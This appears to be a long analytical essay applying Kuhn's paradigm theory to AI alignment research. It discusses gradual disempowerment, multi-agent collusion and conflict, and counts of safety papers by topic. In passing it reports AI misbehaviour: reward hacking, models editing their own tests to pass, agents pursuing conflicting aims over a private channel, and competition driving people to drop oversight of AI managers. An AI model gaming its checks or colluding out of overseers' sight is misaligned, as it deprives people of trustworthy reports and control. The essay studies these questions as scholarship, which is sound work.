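Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and emergent misalignment all concern a single system that does something its developers did not want. Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence that could happen even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. Nobody could then identify one system that had failed, so gradual disempowerment is a good test of Kuhn's remark that a paradigm can insulate scientists from important problems they cannot state as puzzles.

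### How institutions could stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these institutions in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because the institutions can't run without human work and thought.
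3. As AI replaces that work, the implicit influence fades, and the explicit kind weakens with it.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that is bad for people. AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.
5. The losses reinforce one another. A company with economic power can influence laws and culture, for example, and these in turn affect who has economic power.
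6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive, and they cannot reverse the change.

The second step matters most. Suppose a government gets 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers strike, it loses 35 percent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If automation later cuts the share from wages to 10 percent, the same strike costs it only 5 percent. The workers still have the right to strike, and no AI system has disobeyed anyone, but the government has much less reason to negotiate. It is hard to measure how much of people's influence depends on their labour being needed, because no society has ever run without human labour.

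### One agent, one reward, one designer

In the reward-maximiser model, J(π) is the expected return of one agent under one reward function, and researchers usually ask whether that function matches what one designer wanted. With several agents, each agent i has its own return, J_i(π_1, …, π_n), which depends on every agent's policy. Usually no combination of policies maximises every return at once.

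Suppose two competing companies, A and B, each have an AI manager. Each board can either review its manager's decisions every month or drop the reviews to save time. The numbers show how much each board likes the result, with company A's first.

| | B keeps reviews | B drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps reviews | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| A drops reviews | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A's board does better by dropping the reviews, so a manager that faithfully serves A's board will recommend dropping them. B's manager will give the same advice. Both boards end up with 3 when they could have had 5 by keeping the reviews, and both have lost some control over their companies. Neither manager has a wrong goal, and neither board chose the wrong reward. The table also leaves out everyone who doesn't sit on a board.

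Game theorists have studied such cases for decades using agents that maximise reward, so the model can cover them if researchers drop the assumption of a single agent. The argument about gradual disempowerment departs further from the model. Nobody designed the rewards in a market or a political system, and those rewards change as people lose influence. The AI systems needn't maximise anything either, since cheap tools that do people's jobs would be enough for the third step. Only the fourth step resembles the older worries, because there an institution's incentives act as a badly chosen reward, though one that a developer can't correct by retraining a model.

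### Earlier warnings from inside the field

Alignment researchers had made similar arguments for years. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classified research by the number of people delegating tasks and the number of AI systems receiving them. They observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk dealt with one person and one system. They suggested that researchers preferred this case because it was "conceptually simpler", and because it was still difficult to get an AI to do what even one person wants.

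Critch and Krueger thought this focus could mislead. They argued that the case of one person and one system won't last long, because once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rivals will want to build their own. They also avoided basing their argument on superintelligence, because the usual case for its danger seemed to assume something close to a rational agent. One of their scenarios is an economy of automated companies that mine, manufacture and trade with one another until people have nothing left to bargain with. No single team would have built that economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

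They did not claim that people would fail to cope. In favour of optimism, they cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Against it, they cited the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted in ways that nobody had planned.

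Andrew Critch developed the economic scenario in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. They supply people with cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch told the story twice more, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up, and it ended the same way each time.

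He called the common cause a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that the roles in such a process, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the particular agents do.

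Critch did not reject explanations in terms of agents. He compared the two views to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels and suggest different treatments. One could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, or reduce the competitive pressure. But he worried that there was almost no overlap between technical researchers who thought about extinction and those who studied group behaviour.

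### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, brought many of these people together. Its 44 authors included Kulveit and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The report divides failures among AI systems into three types, according to the agents' goals and what people want from them. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars that are both trying to avoid a crash follow different rules about who gives way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as with the two boards. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as programs that set prices might.

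Hammond and colleagues also listed seven factors that can lead to these failures. One is selection pressure, since competition may favour agents with undesirable dispositions. Another is emergent agency, in which a group of harmless systems acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. Agents that are each aligned with their own user can still come into conflict if the users' interests differ.

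The three types are easier to turn into puzzles than the decline of human influence is. Researchers who ask whether two agents are colluding still assume agents with goals, and they can look for collusion in an experiment. To ask whether an economy still serves people, they have to assume some account of what serving people means, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument has no agreed test for that.

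### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

Many alignment researchers doubted that these stories described a new problem. When Critch published his, critics replied that the automated companies were misaligned in the ordinary sense. A company that served its shareholders, they argued, would not let them run out of drinking water. If its managers saw disaster coming, they would warn the shareholders and help them make agreements with other companies. In the example of the two boards, each manager could explain that both companies were heading for 3 and draft a contract that gave both 5. Governments would have advisers too, and a few large states have enough power to make companies comply.

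One critic added that competition would wear down human values only very slowly. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one spends a little more on people and reinvests 95 percent. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that company will have grown about 6,900-fold, and its share of the economy will have fallen by less than a third.

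Critch answered that companies gain more by dropping human oversight than by saving. A board that insists on regular reviews slows its company down, so it tells its AI manager to go ahead without them, while wishing that other boards would not do the same. He also treated alignment as a matter of degree. If each of 10,000 successive decisions keeps 99.99 percent of what the board cares about, only 37 percent is left at the end. His critics said that a manager that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard case of misalignment. The dispute is therefore partly about what "misalignment" means and partly a practical one about whether researchers should work on better-aligned systems or on ways for the systems' owners to strike bargains.

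The 2025 paper met the same objection. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compared a well-designed assistant to prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, and an independent agent to someone who carries her around. The commenter suggested that people might keep their influence if everyone had such an assistant. In the discussion, the disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues came down to whether everyone would get an AI aligned to them and whether that would be enough to preserve their influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economic changes point to a great concentration of power among some humans rather than the disempowerment of all. People who stay rich would also continue to decide what kind of culture AI produces, because they would be paying for it.

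Defenders of the argument reply that a warning doesn't make people act on it. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, and governments have still done too little. Leaders who expected to lose all power would have a stronger motive to act than they have over the climate, so the comparison is imperfect. The objection works well against stories in which the owners of AI companies are ruined along with everyone else. It is weaker for people who own little, because an adviser can only help its users use the power they have. In the example of the strike, an honest AI could tell the workers exactly how little their strike would affect the government.

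A different criticism comes from *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), which looks for the mechanisms behind such scenarios. It points out that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', all assume uninterrupted AI progress. This is a fair point about their structure, though AI progress has so far given little reason to expect a halt.

### Attempts to make the problem workable

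Kulveit and colleagues called for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep whole social systems in line with human interests, and proposed ways of measuring human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) summarised their priorities as distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace people, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence collapses, and measuring which remedies work. It added that even within military AI, the field still needed a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

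Some researchers have since supplied formal definitions for smaller versions of the problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who relies on one AI adviser. It defines a disempowerment index at time t as

Dis_t = V_alone − E[V_t]

V_alone is how well the person could have done at the start without the adviser, and E[V_t] is how well she can expect to do at time t, given how she now behaves. Both are measured against her original goals. If she could have reached 100 alone and can now expect only 80, the index is 20. A good adviser lowers the index. The model covers a person who keeps her goals but loses the power to achieve them. The possibility that the adviser changes what she wants is left for later work.

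*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a second person, a bystander who shares a simulated grid world with an AI assistant and its user. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer its user's goal and help her reach it, the bystander lost power in 96 percent of the generated layouts. When it tried instead to increase its user's influence over what happened, the bystander lost power in 27 percent. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The experiment shows that helping one person can disempower another, which is one step in the larger argument, but the simulation has only two people and does not include markets or governments.

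Experiments with groups of language models come closer to the two boards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes several. In one, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse by ethical criteria. In another, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel for messages, and some agents used the channel to pursue conflicting aims, which lowered the group's performance. Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. He adds that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so a critic could still attribute the failures to them.

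*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with language models for signs that people were coming away with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that were not really their own. Such effects could lead to gradual disempowerment through competition. If teams of people and AI produce work that doesn't reflect human values but is cheaper or better than what people produce alone, that work may come to dominate the economy and culture. Researchers have also begun a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much influence people are losing. Others are training language models only on text from before a given date, to test methods of forecasting social change against what actually happened.

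Most of the formal work so far has made the problem tractable by returning to models of a single AI system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. It models one agent that optimises within a constraint on human welfare, with no competition and no misaligned final goal, and derives that the agent's choices leave people with formal authority but no real influence. The older single-agent methods can evidently produce this outcome, but a remedy for that agent would do nothing about competition between companies.

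### Was the obstacle the model or the difficulty?

Some evidence suggests that a habit of thinking about one agent slowed research. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, observed that AI safety researchers focused largely on whether an agent's programmed objective matches what people want. They thought this focus limited the field's study of society to catastrophes that threaten human survival. The first response to Critch's story also fits Kuhn's account. Critics asked which system was misaligned, which presupposes that at least one was, and so turned an unfamiliar problem back into the one they already worked on.

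But the critics also had arguments about shareholders, savings and governments, and these address the problem as Critch stated it. In the same discussion, he predicted that researchers concerned with extinction would neglect such problems for at least another three to five years, largely because they doubted that the technical work he proposed would help. People can only doubt that a line of research will help if they know about it. Critch also listed earlier discussions by writers close to the field, including an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about an economy that runs without humans, published in 2016, the same year as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

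Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They explain this without mentioning reward, saying that groups of advanced agents were still rare and that even single agents posed many unsolved problems, for which they cite the 2016 list. The first reason has since weakened. The Australian Government's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) describes organisations as rapidly deploying agents, and has a section on failures that arise when agents interact.

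However, simple programs can produce social feedback, so rarity is a poor reason for neglecting it. Großmann cites a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, in which a program sends more police to one district, the police record more crime there, and the program then sends still more police. Alignment researchers could have studied cases like this at the time, but mostly other people did.

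The assumption that there is one AI and one user seems to have hindered the study of gradual disempowerment more than the assumption that the AI maximises reward. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning routinely use reward-maximising agents and, as Critch noted, had been using them to study alliances and the overuse of shared resources. Others took up the problem of gradual disempowerment fairly quickly once Kulveit and colleagues had described it at length. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published a version of their work that same year, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* presents it as a way that people could lose control even if nobody builds a power-seeking AI. Researchers still lack a rule for recognising a solution, and they have not agreed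 on what measurement would show that a society's people could no longer take back control.

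## What counts of published papers show about which failures are studied

Famous cases such as reward hacking, wireheading and emergent misalignment can give a misleading idea of what most researchers work on. Several groups have counted published papers by topic. If the reward-maximiser model determines which failures researchers study, these counts should show many papers on failures that follow from the model and few on other failures.

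### Peer-reviewed papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of academic publications in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383, most of them peer-reviewed. They sorted these into eight types of risk, listed here from the most studied to the least:

1. Noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data
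2. Lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect
3. System misspecification, or misunderstanding what the system is for
4. Lack of control enforcement, including goals that don't match human preferences
5. Unsafe exploration
6. Adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a system
7. Non-stationary distributions, or conditions that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour

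The last type includes agents that rewrite their own code, agents that seize their reward, and corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it. Theorists derived these failures from idealised maximisers. The most studied type concerns systems such as image classifiers, which have no goal. This is good evidence that the strong thesis is false of peer-reviewed research, because the reward-maximiser model cannot have kept researchers away from other failures if most of them were studying those failures.

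However, the ranking partly reflects how the search was done. A paper found through the databases had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians routinely use "robust" for methods that tolerate noise. Wireheading also appears under lack of control enforcement, so the count for the bottom category understates how much it is studied. Many of the 383 papers report training simulated agents by reinforcement learning, but using that method assumes only that training selects for behaviour that earns reward.

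Other counts of published papers show a similar pattern. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and found that reward hacking was still one of the smaller topics three years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most of the growth came from research on explaining AI decisions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, nearly all from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 35 percent are about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 19 percent are about red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and 18 percent are about alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, deal with scheming and deception, control of untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

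### Forums and company laboratories

These counts may cover the wrong people. Kuhn held that paradigms belong to communities. In his 1969 postscript, he recommended identifying a community from its conferences, circulated drafts and citations before asking what its members share. Someone who works on noisy labels may publish under the heading of AI safety without having thought about an agent that seizes control of its reward.

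People who do think about such agents often publish elsewhere. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out many preprints and company reports, as well as discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post essays. Turner's essay on reward and Critch's stories about automated companies appeared on such forums, and OpenAI reported the boat race on its own website. The review had no systematic way of finding them. Juric and colleagues pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work.

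*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) analyses the text of Alignment Forum posts as well as papers. It divides the material into five clusters, with theoretical work mostly on the Forum and applied work mostly on the preprint server arXiv. Arguments about ideal agents are theoretical, so a count that omits the Forum will understate how common they are.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) filled part of this gap by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. It compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The concerns that appeared almost only in the safety papers included tampering with reward signals, mesa-optimisation and unsafe exploration, but also collusion between agents and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. A researcher can study either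 of the last two without assuming that anything maximises reward.

The companies that build the most capable systems have their own priorities. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in one category.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
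| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted systems | 0 |

The count of zero papers on interactions between AI systems is too low. DeepMind had published tests of how well agents cooperate, but the search missed papers whose first author worked elsewhere or whose title lacked the right keywords. The count of three papers on power-seeking is more informative, since theorists predict power-seeking of a maximiser more often than any other behaviour.

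The largest category depends on a different assumption, that a number can represent what people want. Much research on human feedback trains a system on scores derived from people's preferences. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined 281 papers from the main archive of language-processing research and found the same assumption. In 75 of them, alignment meant optimising for preferences, usually with no theory of the values or norms behind them. The most common label for what a paper was trying to align was "underspecified". The search terms included "feedback" and "preferences", which would favour such papers. Even so, this assumption is more likely to be an unexamined presupposition of published research than the claim that trained systems want reward.

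### Safety and ethics as separate communities

People often say that another field, AI ethics, studies what alignment research leaves out. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Classified by keywords, 44.6 percent of the selected papers were purely about safety, 45.9 percent purely about ethics, and 9.5 percent mixed. The safety keywords included "reward hacking" and "power-seeking", and the ethics keywords included "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights".

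Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, and reported that 83.1 percent of the links were within one camp. If two groups of about these sizes chose co-authors at random, the figure would be around 50 percent, so authors do favour their own camp. However, 51 percent of the authors in this network had used keywords from both fields. If the calculation counts only links between people assigned to one camp or the other, the separate rates for safety authors (73.5 percent) and ethics authors (68.2 percent) give exactly 83.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one camp, and either choice makes the field look more divided.

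Their measure of distance shows a smaller gap. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But such chains connected only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Co-authorship shows who works together, which depends heavily on who shares an employer, a grant or a method. It is much weaker evidence of what people assume. Turner and van Merwijk disagreed about what the language of reward had done to alignment research, yet any count based on co-authorship would put both in the safety camp. A student can also pick up the reward-maximiser model from a textbook without meeting anyone who believes it. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional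 separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields.

References come closer to measuring the exchange of ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in their 2026 study that 75 percent of ethics papers never mentioned the safety field and 60 percent of safety papers never mentioned ethics. They classed 95.4 percent of all the papers as not engaging with the other field. A language model made these judgements, and the researchers' own scores for the papers they checked at first agreed with it only moderately. Much of this lack of engagement may also be ordinary specialisation, since a paper on noisy labels has little reason to discuss ethics.

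The split resembles Kuhn's description of scientists who leave a problem to another discipline. Safety researchers tend to look for failures in the system and its objective, while ethics researchers look for them in the institutions that build and use it. But AI ethics grew out of critical theory and the social study of technology, and its researchers would probably have taken up discrimination and surveillance whatever alignment researchers thought about reward.

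### Categories inherited from 2016

Most of these counts are biased towards the five problems listed in 2016. Roytburg and Miller took safety keywords from surveys organised around those problems. Delaney and colleagues used the 2016 list as one of their main sources for categories, and Juric and colleagues searched for three of its topics by name. Research on a failure that the list omitted is therefore less likely to be counted as safety research. The counts' reliance on the list is a modest sign of its influence as an exemplar, and it means that a low count for an unfamiliar failure doesn't prove that nobody studied it.

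Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reduced this bias in *The AI Risk Repository* by collecting other people's categories. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into 24 subdomains. Only 7 percent of the documents, or about five, included risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3 percent included the welfare of AI systems. But more than three-quarters covered social, economic or environmental harm, a domain that includes concentrated power and competitive races between developers. So people who list the risks of AI usually include harms that don't require a misaligned agent, like those in the argument about gradual disempowerment. However, listing a risk is much easier than researching it. The average document also covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so the absence of any one topic is weak evidence of a blind spot.

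### Undone science

Sociologists such as Scott Frickel and David Hess use the term "undone science" for research that campaigners or affected communities think would be valuable but that nobody funds or completes. On this view, a question may go unanswered because the people who want the answer don't control the money or the data, even if every researcher understands it.

Few papers study addiction to AI products. According to *Brainrot* (2026), about 2,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with safety, but only 10 of some 18,000 papers concerned addiction, loss of skills and similar threats to mental health. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities and found none on addiction or on users' relationships with chatbots, even though the companion service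 Character.AI already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots were addictive and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

The reward-maximiser model is a poor explanation for this gap, because the problem is easy to describe in the model's terms. A chatbot that maximises a reward for the time users spend with it will try to keep them talking. Something other than the model must have kept researchers from studying this problem.

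Strauss and colleagues mainly blame company interests. Companies hold the records of what users do with their products, and they have commercial and legal reasons not to publish evidence of harm. University researchers would like to study this harm but can't get the records. The publication counts fit this explanation. Universities in the sample published about 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI as companies did, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). Delaney and colleagues likewise suggest that companies work on human feedback partly because it makes their products more useful. A failure that arises between several companies' systems is hard to blame on any one of them, so preventing it does little for a company's reputation.

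Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk that treats the AI model itself as the source of danger. Of their explanations, this is the closest to Kuhn's. It fits company research on alignment and evaluation better than it fits the conference papers in *Whose Safety?*, very few of which study catastrophic risks. Their own figures also complicate it, because reward hacking, a topic that follows readily from the reward-maximiser model, was among the neglected ones. They counted it with flattery and persuasion in their search for neglected "behavioural" risks, and the whole group came to about 22 papers out of some 5,100, after dividing the credit for joint papers among institutions.

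Ease of measurement also explains a good deal about which failures are studied. *Whose Safety?* found that 93.8 percent of safety papers relied on automated scores, compared with 68.5 percent of ethics papers, and that only about 1 percent of safety papers studied people. Nobody can run an automated test of whether a society has lost control of its economy. Kuhn might reply that a preference for certain measurements is part of a paradigm. If so, the paradigm belongs to machine learning in general, where researchers expect a new method to beat old ones on a benchmark whether or not they believe that AI systems maximise reward.

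Researchers could not study some failures until there were systems that could show them. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling untrusted systems up to July 2024, when few AI agents could do much damage by themselves. This does not explain the research on emergent misalignment, which small models can show too. Company interests do not explain it either. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies had little incentive to build misaligned models for study, but all three of the companies they examined went on to study this effect. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of an online review of research agendas, lists 17 papers on emergent misalignment, compared with 11 on written rules and values for models. The difference was that somebody had published an experiment that needed few resources and that others could copy, which is how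 Kuhn thought an exemplar works.

Funding is the hardest explanation to assess, because none of these counts records who paid for the papers. It may also be impossible to separate from the community's beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe an AI safety community held together by web forums, career advice and prize competitions as well as research. Cohen wrote his essay on reward-seeking agents for such a competition. If the people who award grants and prizes learned from the same examples as the applicants, they will fund work based on the shared model, and a count of papers can't show whether the funding or the model determined which failures were studied.

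### Data that would separate the causes

Each of these explanations predicts that some topics will be rare, so counting the papers on each topic cannot show which is right. The explanations differ in what they predict would end the neglect.

| Explanation | Research on the topic should grow when |
|---|---|
| Company interests | outside researchers get access to company data |
| Ease of measurement | someone publishes an automatic test for the failure |
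| Limits of current systems | a widely available system starts to show the failure |
| Funding | a funder offers money for the topic |
| The reward-maximiser model | researchers adopt another picture of an AI system, and nothing else changes |

Historians could compare the dates of such events with the number of papers that followed, but the events often happen at the same time. The first paper on emergent misalignment supplied both a test and a striking example, and also made many researchers think harder about personas. Comparing people who differ in only one respect would be more informative. Within a single company, for instance, researchers who trained in reinforcement learning and researchers who trained in language processing have much the same funding, data and commercial pressures. If they still choose to study different failures, their training is a likely reason.

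Rejected papers would be even more useful to study, because counts of published papers leave them out. The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. If reviewers of papers on social harms mostly asked for larger experiments, that would suggest that measurement was the obstacle. If they wrote that the topic was too vague to count as safety research, or belonged in another field, Kuhn's account would look much stronger.

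Researchers could also test the strong thesis with an experiment, much as Evans's team surveyed people before announcing emergent misalignment. They could describe one failure in two ways, as the result of an agent pursuing reward or of a character the model had adopted, and ask each participant whether a project on it deserved a grant. Both versions would have the same cost, method and expected harm. If alignment researchers preferred the reward version and other machine-learning researchers did not, neither cost nor difficulty could explain the difference.

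A future count could record each paper's assumptions as well as its topic. Every existing count treats papers on reward hacking alike, whether or not the problems they study would still make sense if reward were not one of the system's goals.

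## Where Kuhn's account fits the cases and where it fails

The history of a single problem can often show how people came to work on it, which counts of papers can't. The table compares the six cases using the same four questions about the reward-maximiser model.

| Case | Did the model produce the problem? | Could researchers state it without the model? | What did they do with contrary results? | Who studied what the model left out? |
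|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 list | In part | Yes, except for wireheading | Later definitions dropped the claim that systems want reward | Ethics researchers, and later alignment researchers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | No, it came from doubts that an agent's goal matches its reward | Yes, as a spurious correlation | Some gave the maximiser a different goal; others counted the results against the model | Alignment researchers |
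| Wireheading | Yes | Only by assuming an agent that judges success by what it observes | Some made reward one possible goal among several; others gave up the model | Alignment researchers |
| Emergent misalignment | No, researchers found it by accident | Yes | They used a model of personas alongside it | Alignment researchers |
| Inconsistent failures | Only as something to argue against | Yes, if the task has a right answer | They disputed the measure | Alignment researchers |
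| Gradual disempowerment | No | Yes | Critics redescribed it as ordinary misalignment | Alignment researchers, though mostly outsiders studied the simpler examples |

Wireheading is the only case with a plain yes in the first column. One problem on the 2016 list came directly from the model, which also provided a way of describing several others. The study of inconsistent failures is an odder case because it used the picture of a single-minded agent as a target. Kuhn's account leaves little room for that, because he thought people doing normal science take their paradigm for granted and do not test it.

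The last column counts more against the strong thesis. In every case, people inside alignment research studied what the model left out, though outsiders sometimes studied it first. But the choice of cases favours this result, because someone eventually studied all six failures. A failure that nobody noticed because of the model would not be in the table.

### Problems, examples and repairs

Kuhn's account works best for wireheading, because the reward-maximiser model supplied both the problem and the standard for judging a remedy. A paradigm can also make a measurement worth taking. In the chapter after *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn mentions Atwood's machine, which gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law almost a century after the *Principia*. He wrote that its measurements would have meant nothing without Newton's theory. The grader gap is similar, because few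 people would care how often a language model writes list comprehensions unless they were asking whether it is trying to please its grader. The theory doesn't determine the result, though, and the gap was small in one of the models that had learned to edit its tests.

The field's teaching examples fit Kuhn's account too. In an early response to Kuhn, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, the philosopher and linguist Margaret Masterman argued that a paradigm starts as something concrete, a picture or device that people know from one setting and use to represent something else. Biologists, for example, thought of the chemistry of genes as a language with letters, words and punctuation. Masterman thought that a crude analogy like this breaks down if people extend it too far.

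The cleaning robot is this kind of picture. It has an owner, a room and a score, and researchers have used it to think about systems that have nothing to do with cleaning. It extends naturally to a coding agent that edits its tests, because there too somebody sets a task and the score fails to capture it, but not to an economy that gradually stops serving people, which has no owner and no single robot. Researchers who had learned from the robot would have found the economic problem unfamiliar even if they never believed that AI systems maximise reward.

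Researchers also absorbed contrary results by repairing the model, as Kuhn would expect. After the CoinRun result, they could still treat the agent as a maximiser by changing the goal they attributed to it. But Hubinger and his colleagues had described this possibility two years before the experiment, and a correction announced in advance is more credible than one added to save a theory from a contrary observation. The critics who asked which system was misaligned in Critch's story about automated companies are a better example of Kuhn's point.

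### Schools with their own paradigms

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. They disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI system will be, what it would mean for one to behave well, and which results count as progress. Readers often can't tell what an essay assumes unless they know who wrote it. If the field has no paradigm, it seems that the model of a reward-maximising agent cannot be a paradigm that decides which failures are studied.

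Masterman's essay suggests an answer by separating two conditions that she thought Kuhn had wrongly treated as one. In non-paradigm science, nobody has a technique that works, all facts seem equally relevant, and everyone starts again from first principles. In multiple-paradigm science, there are too many paradigms. Each technique defines a field in which people solve puzzles and make progress, but that field is narrower than the subject they set out to understand. The fields' working definitions also conflict, so people keep arguing about fundamentals and the subject as a whole does not advance. Masterman thought that psychology, the social sciences and the information sciences were in this condition when she wrote.

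Her description fits alignment research well. Researchers who design impact penalties, measure reward hacking in code, or fine-tune models on bad advice each have agreed test cases, and their definitions conflict. In the study of inconsistent failures, an error that a model makes every time resembles misalignment, while scattered errors resemble an industrial accident. Researchers on emergent misalignment count a malicious answer as misaligned even if the model gives it only once in twenty attempts. The same answers could therefore look like an accident in one study and serious misalignment in another.

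Kuhn's 1969 postscript largely accepts the point about schools. He wrote that the members of every scientific community, including the schools of a pre-paradigm period, share the kinds of things he had called a paradigm. In his account, a maturing field acquires a more useful kind of paradigm, which identifies challenging puzzles and gives clever people confidence that they can solve them. He also wrote that a group that shares a paradigm may have a hundred members or fewer.

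So the thesis still holds, but for fewer researchers. The reward-maximiser model most plausibly confined the fairly small group of theorists who worked on ideal agents. Turner's regret about the hours he spent on power-seeking theorems is evidence about that group, but only weak evidence about researchers who came to alignment from language processing or who studied noisy labels. Kuhn noted that scientists often belong to several communities at once, and a theorist who also trains language models can learn a different picture of AI systems from her colleagues in that work.

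The reward-maximiser model may not have started in alignment research. Turner had met the idea of maximising reward in a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and so had many people who never worked on alignment. Alignment research drew on reinforcement learning and language-model research, each of which had its own training and standard problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* points out that Kuhn excluded fields like biochemistry, which formed by recombining mature specialties.

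Masterman also warned that researchers in such fields may begin to imitate one another before anyone has checked that a technique suits the subject. She thought the danger was greatest where computers could give a false impression of efficiency. A benchmark that counts poor engineering as reward hacking carries this risk. It produces exact scores and a clear ranking, so other researchers can easily build on it without settling what it measures.

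### Critics who stayed in the field

Kuhn thought a profession ignores people who will not accept its paradigm. The Frenchman Nollet had been the most influential electrician in continental Europe, but after Benjamin Franklin's theory won, Nollet lived, in Franklin's words, to see himself the last of his sect apart from one disciple. Alignment researchers have treated their critics differently. Turner published his objection to the reward-maximiser model on one of the field's main forums, where leading researchers argued with him. Hubinger criticised terminology he had helped to introduce.

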